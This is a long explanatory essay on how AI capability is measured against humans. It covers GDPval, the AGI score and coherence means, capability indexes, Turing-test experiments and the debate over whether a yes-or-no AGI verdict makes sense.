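RE-Bench and the time horizon use software to score results, which rules out most office work because there is no automatic test for a good legal brief or care plan. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, relies on professional judgment instead. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them based on their own work. A professional and a model each produce the document, spreadsheet or other product. Experts from the same occupation then compare the two without knowing which is which.

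At the release, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These percentages count ties as successes for the model. If a model wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20%, it scores 60%, but the professionals would also score 60% by the same rule. A score just above 50% therefore doesn't mean that the experts usually preferred the model. A score of 83.0% is much stronger evidence that they did, because they preferred the professionals' work in only 17% of comparisons.

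GDPval covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite, and its judges can consider things that software misses, such as tone and layout. But each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. Employees often have to find out what the client wants, ask for missing information and revise a draft after criticism. GDPval doesn't measure how well a model does these things.

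A blind comparison also can't show whether either product was good enough to use. If a professional and a model both write a report that the manager has to redo, the model can still win. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability. These results don't contradict GDPval's, because the tasks and models were different.

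## Many scores: profiles, levels and single numbers

A time horizon or an exam score covers one kind of work, so claiming that a system is at human level in general requires many such results. Some researchers combine them into one number, while others report them separately in a cognitive profile, where each score compares the system with people.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To turn this definition into a number, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped almost all major IQ tests since the late 1990s. Psychologists developed the theory with factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers: dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a map for a route, at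 the bottom; broad abilities, such as visual processing, in the middle; and general intelligence at the top.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each one a tenth of the total score. The table shows the results as percentages of full marks.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
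| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average (the AGI score) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's ten scores average 57. They also illustrate jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities relative to people's. The table understates this unevenness because no score can go above 100. A model far better at mathematics than any educated adult gets the same 100 as one that just meets the standard.

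The zero for storing long-term memories means that neither model could keep new information, such as an address a user mentioned, from one day to the next. Developers work around this by putting old material back into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes too much computation and becomes too unreliable for work that builds up over weeks.

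The total depends on how the abilities are divided. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability with a score of 20, GPT-5 would average 61 over nine abilities. Leaving out speed instead would give it 60. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and that graders could reach different scores because the framework describes tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions.

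One of their zeros already looks doubtful. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which is worth one point of the total. Their example of an adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 made about 83% of its choices correctly on the easy version and completed all six rules. A perfect score would take luck, because a mistake is the only sign that the rule has changed. The two tests may have used different settings, but accepting the later result would raise GPT-5's total to 58.

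It is also unclear what a person would score. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, so many graduates would presumably score lower. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it has 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and several of the weaknesses that lowered its score, such as vision, have since shrunk a lot in newer models.

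### How much one weak ability should count

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for storing memories. But a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 by that measure.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a compromise, based on a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

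Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

The argument for this measure is that abilities depend on one another. A person who can't remember what they read this morning will struggle to write a report on it, however well they reason. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, warning that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

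But the coherence scores are very sensitive to ability scores near zero. A true zero makes M(p) zero for every p below 0, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storing memories instead of 0%, its ordinary average would rise by 0.1 points and its coherence score by about 12. No grader can measure memory that precisely. The paper also supports the figure of 24 by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark. These percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence.

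A deeper problem with the geometric mean is that it ignores the task, even though how much a weakness matters depends on whether the task requires that ability. A deaf scholar with a zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would have a geometric mean of 0, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

### A percentile for each faculty

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind framework, gives no total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

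Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms.

This fixes two faults of the AGI score. The human standard is measured rather than described, and a percentile can show that a system performs well above the typical adult. The framework also treats speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware.

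A system above the median on all ten faculties would "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample", according to the paper. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024.

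The framework still needs averages within each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes both knowledge of facts and memory for events, and a model could be excellent at one and very poor at the other. Its memory percentile would then have the same fault as GPT-5's working-memory total. The paper does not specify how to combine tasks, though it suggests statistical models that account for differences in task difficulty.

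The framework is still a plan. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

DeepMind researchers had proposed a coarser scheme, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It sorts systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Each level has a narrow version, for a single task or field, and a general version, for a wide range of tasks, so a chess program can outplay every person and still be classed as narrow.

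Levels of AGI compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, while the newer framework compares them with a cross-section of adults, which is a much lower standard in specialised fields. A general level in Levels of AGI requires good performance on most cognitive tasks, so a system could reach one despite a serious gap in one faculty, which the newer framework's ten percentiles would show.

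### People on a scale built for models

Many models have never taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method compares models with no test in common through other models that share tests with them. For example, if model A beats model B on one benchmark and B beats C on another, A probably has more ability than C.

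Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its equation, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles the one that Tan and colleagues used for children:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

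The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum, according to its *FAQ*. A model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and neither score compares the model with people.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add that reference by entering groups of people into the data as if they were models. It used published human scores and Ho and colleagues' original scale.

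| Group | Estimated capability | Model at a similar level |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

This ranking looks sensible only because the lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple puzzles. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts.

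The equation explains why. It estimates difficulty mainly from models' scores, so a benchmark that people find easy and models find hard gets a high D. Suppose such a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. An average adult who scores 90% on it gets a capability of

C = 150 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) / 0.1 = 172.

A chemist who scores 70% on a chemistry benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and the same slope gets 140 + ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 0.1 = 148. The chemist would probably have scored 90% on the first benchmark too, but nobody tested chemists on it. When the lab filled in some of the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high.

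There are also few human scores, only two to four for most groups. The "top performer" combines scores from presumably two different people, a leading player at guessing where photographs were taken and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the experts' scores is the rough estimate of 89.8% for MMLU. The skilled generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below chance because of how its makers chose the questions.

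More data would fix some of these problems, but it could not produce a single ranking of questions by difficulty that is right for both people and models. Ordinary adults find common-sense questions easier than graduate chemistry, while many models have done better on the chemistry.

### Rating what each task requires

A different approach, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), starts by rating each question on 18 scales, which cover both abilities, such as reasoning, and areas of knowledge. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the method, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes it as a way to predict performance on new tasks and explain failures. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

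A question about a contract might require a high level of legal knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might require the opposite. A model's ability on one scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that don't require a higher level on any other scale. If a model fails the contract question and its legal knowledge is two levels below what the question requires, its profile suggests why, whereas a plain benchmark score would only record the failure.

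Adding a new model to the data doesn't change other models' ADeLe profiles, because the ratings describe the questions. In the ECI, by contrast, new results can shift a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore every model's score. ADeLe's weak point is its ratings, which language models produce by following written rubrics. A flaw in how those models rate difficulty would affect every profile.

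*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to newer systems, with eight groups of abilities. Its formula gives the most weight to the ability that falls furthest short of what a task requires. This method avoids the objection to the geometric mean, because a deaf scholar would lose nothing on a task that involves no sound.

Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall capability of the systems it compares. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, were among the weakest. These results compare abilities on a scale of task demands, not with a sample of people, so they don't show whether any of a system's abilities, strong or weak, is better than most people's.

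### A test with no human reference

A system's percentile among people can't rise any further once it outperforms everyone in the sample. People also find it hard to write questions they can't answer themselves. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) therefore designed a test whose difficulty comes from a small language model instead of people.

Each item is a sequence to continue. One begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, and the rule is the first letter of each chemical element in order. Making up a rule and writing out its sequence is much easier than working backwards from the sequence to the rule, so a weak model can set problems for a stronger one.

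An item is fair only if no other similarly simple rule gives a different answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check. If the rule is that the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is that every letter after a appears twice, the next letter is d.

The difficulty of an item is the cost of the cheapest hint that lets the small model continue the sequence correctly:

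difficulty = cost of the hint + log₂(number of tokens the model then needs).

The size of a hint in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the small model gives to the hint's words after reading the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits. If the model then needs 4,096 tokens to work out the answer, that adds 12 bits, for a total of 22. Each extra bit doubles the search a solver would need in the worst case.

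Of 151 items, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B as the small model. Hernández-Orallo gave those 51 to twelve other models. Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate falls below one in three at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. The test could therefore still measure improvement in better models, although few items are harder than 190 bits.

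The ranking of models had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI, but only ten of the models have an ECI, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The scale also depends on which small model is used. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, only 32 items passed, and many difficulties were higher.

A test like this can rank systems after human scores have stopped being useful, but it can't show that a system is superhuman. No people took this one, and continuing sequences is one narrow skill. If a sample of adults took the same 51 items, their scores would provide a human reference point on the scale.

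### Is there a general factor?

Anyone who combines scores into a single number assumes that the scores have something in common. For people, this assumption has good support. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, g, as the cause. Later researchers confirmed the correlations many times.

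Models' scores on different benchmarks show similar correlations. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

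Krakauer's own analysis gave an even higher figure. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For 19 models and five benchmarks, that sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with a usual range of 40% to 60% for people.

These percentages need some care, because they depend on the number of tests. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component captures a share of

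(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Five uncorrelated tests would therefore still give 20%. The choice of tests matters as well. Hou and colleagues' 39% for 13 psychological tasks corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.34. The factor looks strongest on benchmarks that developers know about and try to improve on.

#### Why models' scores rise together

Benchmark scores correlate partly because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2021 at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them the same way. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations when the data cover many years. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. That share is still large, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the correlation.

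Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. In separate analyses of each period, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second figure comes from only four models, far too few for a reliable estimate. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

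Krakauer also found that, after removing the first component, the remaining scores on the five benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.24. Removing the component is enough to explain this. The five benchmarks counted almost equally in it, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlation as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor.

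Other analyses provide better evidence of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that requires identifying where photographs were taken. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar pattern in a second component, on which high-scoring models are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. This component was much smaller than the first and only borderline significant.

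#### One factor across models, many abilities within one

Even a perfect correlation between test scores across models wouldn't show that each model has one general ability. Suppose that mathematics improves only with mathematical training data, and translation only with translated texts. A developer with more money buys more of both, so its models are better at both. The two scores would then rise together perfectly across developers because of their budgets, which are not an ability of any model. If a developer removed the translated texts, only translation would get worse.

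Psychologists disagree about g for a similar reason. Some think it is a real capacity, such as the brain's efficiency. Others think tests correlate because they draw on many of the same small processes, or because abilities help each other grow during childhood. All of these theories predict positive correlations, so finding them doesn't show which theory is right. Ilić and Gignac were also cautious about models, and described the common factor as achievement rather than intelligence.

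Researchers could train copies of one model on extra material in a single subject and measure their other abilities, an experiment that would be impossible with people. If reasoning about law improved after training on mathematics alone, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If only mathematics improved, the correlation across models would probably come from differences in budgets, data and release dates.

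A strong general factor is also compatible with extreme jaggedness, because the factor is calculated from differences among models, while jaggedness is measured against people. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 in storing memories. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number ranks the models correctly on both. But if the average adult scores 50 on each, the best model is far above that adult in mathematics and far below in memory. The 2026 workplace study found something like this pattern in real systems, whose profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in their overall level.

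### What a single number is good for

Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't really capture capability, but they use one because it is simple and works well for some purposes, such as following progress over many years. No single benchmark allows this, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent ones get almost everything right on easy ones. On their scale, which combines benchmarks, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A sudden change in that rate could be a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

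A combined score can also predict results on tests it doesn't include. Ho and colleagues' scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is useful when a new model has been run on only some of the tests.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best models. This only requires a ranking of models with rough distances between them, so the lack of a human reference is not a problem. Two of the paper's main results pointed in the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis's index instead.

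None of these uses requires the number to mean the same thing for models and people, but claims such as "above human level" and "57% of the way to AGI" do. A single number is also a poor guide to whether a model suits a particular job. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even though it is very capable in its own field. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays might want such a model.

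## Is it intelligent? The case against a yes-or-no verdict

Most public argument about AI concerns a simpler question than a system's percentile on each ability, namely whether the system is intelligent or, in the industry's version, whether it is AGI. In September 2026 two prominent executives answered yes.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, according to The Next Web (2026), and in the same post he gave the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train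 Astra.

Neither of them named a definition, a test or a score that would count as AGI. AGI Society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and noted that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's own figures for Astra range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test (whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain), the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed components of general intelligence.

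The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it.

Astra's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the magazine that because the G in AGI stands for "general", there will probably never be a single test for it. Anyone who turns Astra's results into a yes or a no has to decide which tests count and how high a score is enough.

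### The case for yes

Seven months earlier, four academics at the University of California San Diego had made a more careful case for yes in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they require both ability in many fields (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth).

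The evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third. They also reject the common demands that a general intelligence be perfect or master every field, because we don't require either of any person. They reject the demand that it work like a human brain as well, because that would rule out every other kind of mind.

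In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. This difference matters to anyone who relies on such ratings. The reply also plays down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, applied to sometimes obscure questions. That description is now outdated, because Navier–Stokes is a well-known problem.

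Two other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what a language model does, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, imagines a table that lists a good reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin's example shows that good answers alone can't prove intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the table. A higher score wouldn't answer either objection, because neither depends on how well a model performs.

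Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a problem in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but they dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans when critics point out that some of those tasks involve one. They can leave out movement, but then "almost all cognitive tasks" means almost all the tasks on their list, and a critic with a different list can reach the opposite verdict from the same evidence.

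### The Turing test has more than two results

The comment's first tier refers to the oldest yes-or-no test in the field, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An experiment of this kind produces a percentage, although people speak of passing or failing the test.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such an experiment in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human.

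| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without that instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without that instruction | 21% |

If passing means that judges choose the program at least as often as the person, the pass mark is 50% and only the first two pass. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Some people treat this prediction as a pass mark of 30%, and by that standard GPT-4.5 passes even without the instruction. A third standard is that judges can't tell the program from the person at all. GPT-4.5 fails this standard with its 73%, because judges who reversed their answers would have identified the machine 73% of the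 time.

The instruction to play a person, which is part of the harness, raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human from well below 50% to well above it. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports the result with that condition, but the claim "AI passes the Turing test" omits it.

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, extended the idea to six tasks: writing captions for images, associating words, conversing, naming objects in a picture, estimating colours and predicting where people look. The newest version of the study covers 72,191 tests, with answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute. An earlier version, with 25,650 tests, measures how easily judges detect the machine:

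detectability = (share of human answers labelled human + share of AI answers labelled AI) / 2.

Detectability is 0.5 if judges guess and 1 if they detect perfectly. When judges read finished conversations, they labelled 66% of the human participants as human and 47% of the AI participants as AI, so detectability was (0.66 + 0.47) / 2, or about 0.57. Detectability was also 0.57 for captions and was 0.53 for word associations. By this measure, the now-old AI systems came close to passing.

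Then the researchers let judges ask their own questions, with GPT-3.5 as the machine, and the judges were right every time. On the original tests, simple software trained to spot AI answers also did much better than the human judges. So whether a system "passes" depends on who the judge is and whether the judge can ask questions.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and its scores on standard performance measures. A system could therefore fail a test of imitation because it answers better than people do. A Policy Forum article in *Science* proposes giving up imitation as the goal, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

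### What researchers answered

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. Because the survey concerned the models of 2024, it is a poor guide to opinion on Astra, but it is more useful for showing where the disagreement comes from.

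Respondents chose from ten criteria for intelligence. Most chose generalisation (handling new kinds of data and situations), at 86%, and adaptability and reasoning, at 83% each. More than half also chose planning, perception, problem solving, acquiring knowledge and achieving goals. Respondents chose similar criteria whatever their career stage or field, but their verdicts differed. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. So people who broadly agreed about what intelligence consists of disagreed about whether these systems had it. They may have had different beliefs about what the systems could do, or they may have required different amounts of each ability, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which.

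The respondents also seem to have judged different entities by different standards. More of them called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent, although few people would rate an ant highly on reasoning. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may mean different things by "intelligent" when they apply it to different entities. Some respondents complained about the survey's format, writing that intelligence is a spectrum. In addition, 62% of respondents thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

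### The argument in four premises

Several writers have concluded that the question itself is at fault. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, makes this its main complaint. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, consider questions such as "is it intelligent?" too imprecise to be the main tools of research and propose detailed profiles instead. The case against yes-or-no verdicts has four premises:

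1. "Intelligent" covers several abilities.
2. In AI systems, these abilities come apart more than they do in people.
3. Any cut-off between intelligent and not intelligent therefore depends on the reference group, the test conditions and the weight given to each ability.
4. A verdict that states none of these can't be checked, and it discards information that people need for decisions.

If all four are true, a simple yes or no is the wrong kind of answer to whether a current AI system is intelligent.

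#### Several abilities or one?

The survey supports the first premise because most respondents chose eight of the ten criteria. But some researchers define intelligence as a single quantity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

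These definitions don't remove the problem. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up performance over all possible environments and gives simpler ones more weight, so it also requires choosing weights. Because the two definitions measure different things, a system can do well by one and badly by the other. The premise is true of the word "intelligence" as researchers use it, even if one of them eventually finds a single quantity that should replace it.

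#### Do abilities come apart more in AI?

The second premise requires only that a single model can be far above the average person in one ability and far below in another. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was far above in working memory and far below in perceptual reasoning. The general factor in test scores appears stronger among models than among people, which would mean that scores on different tests are more closely correlated across models. A single model's abilities can still be uneven compared with the average person's.

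People's abilities can also be uneven. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Such patients are rare, though, while AI systems normally have uneven abilities.

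This premise could become false. Developers are working on the weak abilities, and nothing in the argument shows that they will fail.

#### How much the cut-off depends on choices

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the third premise by applying rival definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

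| What the definition measures | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of levels of AGI | No |
| Profile of abilities compared with an educated adult's | No |
| Efficiency of learning new skills | No |
| Human work replaced | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because AGI isn't a useful yes-or-no category | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual rows may be out of date. The "no" for learning new skills relied on the 2025 ARC puzzles, on which the best competition entry scored 24%. Astra's results on the later games make that verdict less secure. But the disagreement between rows doesn't come from missing data, and new results for one definition don't settle the others. Aguilera Briones also points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't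 specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions.

Test conditions alone can move a system across a cut-off. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, both with the standard harness. If the cut-off for human-like learning were 50%, Astra would fail at low effort and pass at maximum effort.

The verdict also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the AGI score weights its ten abilities equally, so a system that cannot store memories loses only ten points. Reynolds suggests weights based partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-5 scores 64 instead of 57, so a cut-off of 60 would make it generally intelligent under the suggested weights but not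 under equal ones. The objection would lead us to expect a lower score, but the score rises because the suggested weight for storing memories is 7%, less than the 10% it replaces.

#### What a bare verdict leaves out

Huang's statement illustrates the fourth premise, because nobody can check it without first guessing what Huang meant. Anyone who makes such a claim can fix this by adding one sentence with a definition and a test.

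A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop's owner could not have foreseen this from the verdict "AGI has arrived". "It isn't really intelligent" would have been little more useful, because it doesn't indicate which parts of the work the owner could safely have handed over.

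### Vague words are still useful

The most natural objection is that many ordinary words have no exact boundaries. One hair doesn't make the difference between bald and not bald. But if we start with a man who has no hair and add one hair at a time, that rule seems to prove that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but none of them concludes that we should stop calling people bald.

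Chen and colleagues concede that no "bright line" separates general intelligence from its absence, and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They defend their verdict by pointing to clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

However, "bald" and "intelligent" are vague in different ways. The philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree, as in "bald", from uncertainty about which combination of features a word requires, as in "religion". A man with thinning hair is somewhere between two ends of one scale. A system that outperforms almost every adult in mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation is ahead of people on one scale and behind them on another, so moving the cut-off along a single scale doesn't settle how to classify it.

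The objection does show that the fourth premise is too strong as it stands. According to one theory of vagueness, a vague sentence is true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. "A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence" passes this test because it is true under every sensible choice of weights and reference group, so we don't need to specify them.

Sensible criteria for intelligence give different answers for the systems of 2026. Musser's article quotes three people who have thought about AGI for years. Agüera y Arcas believes AI became general when it acquired language. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less training data and computing power, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra works faster but lacks a creative spark. The three could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach different verdicts, because they apply different criteria.

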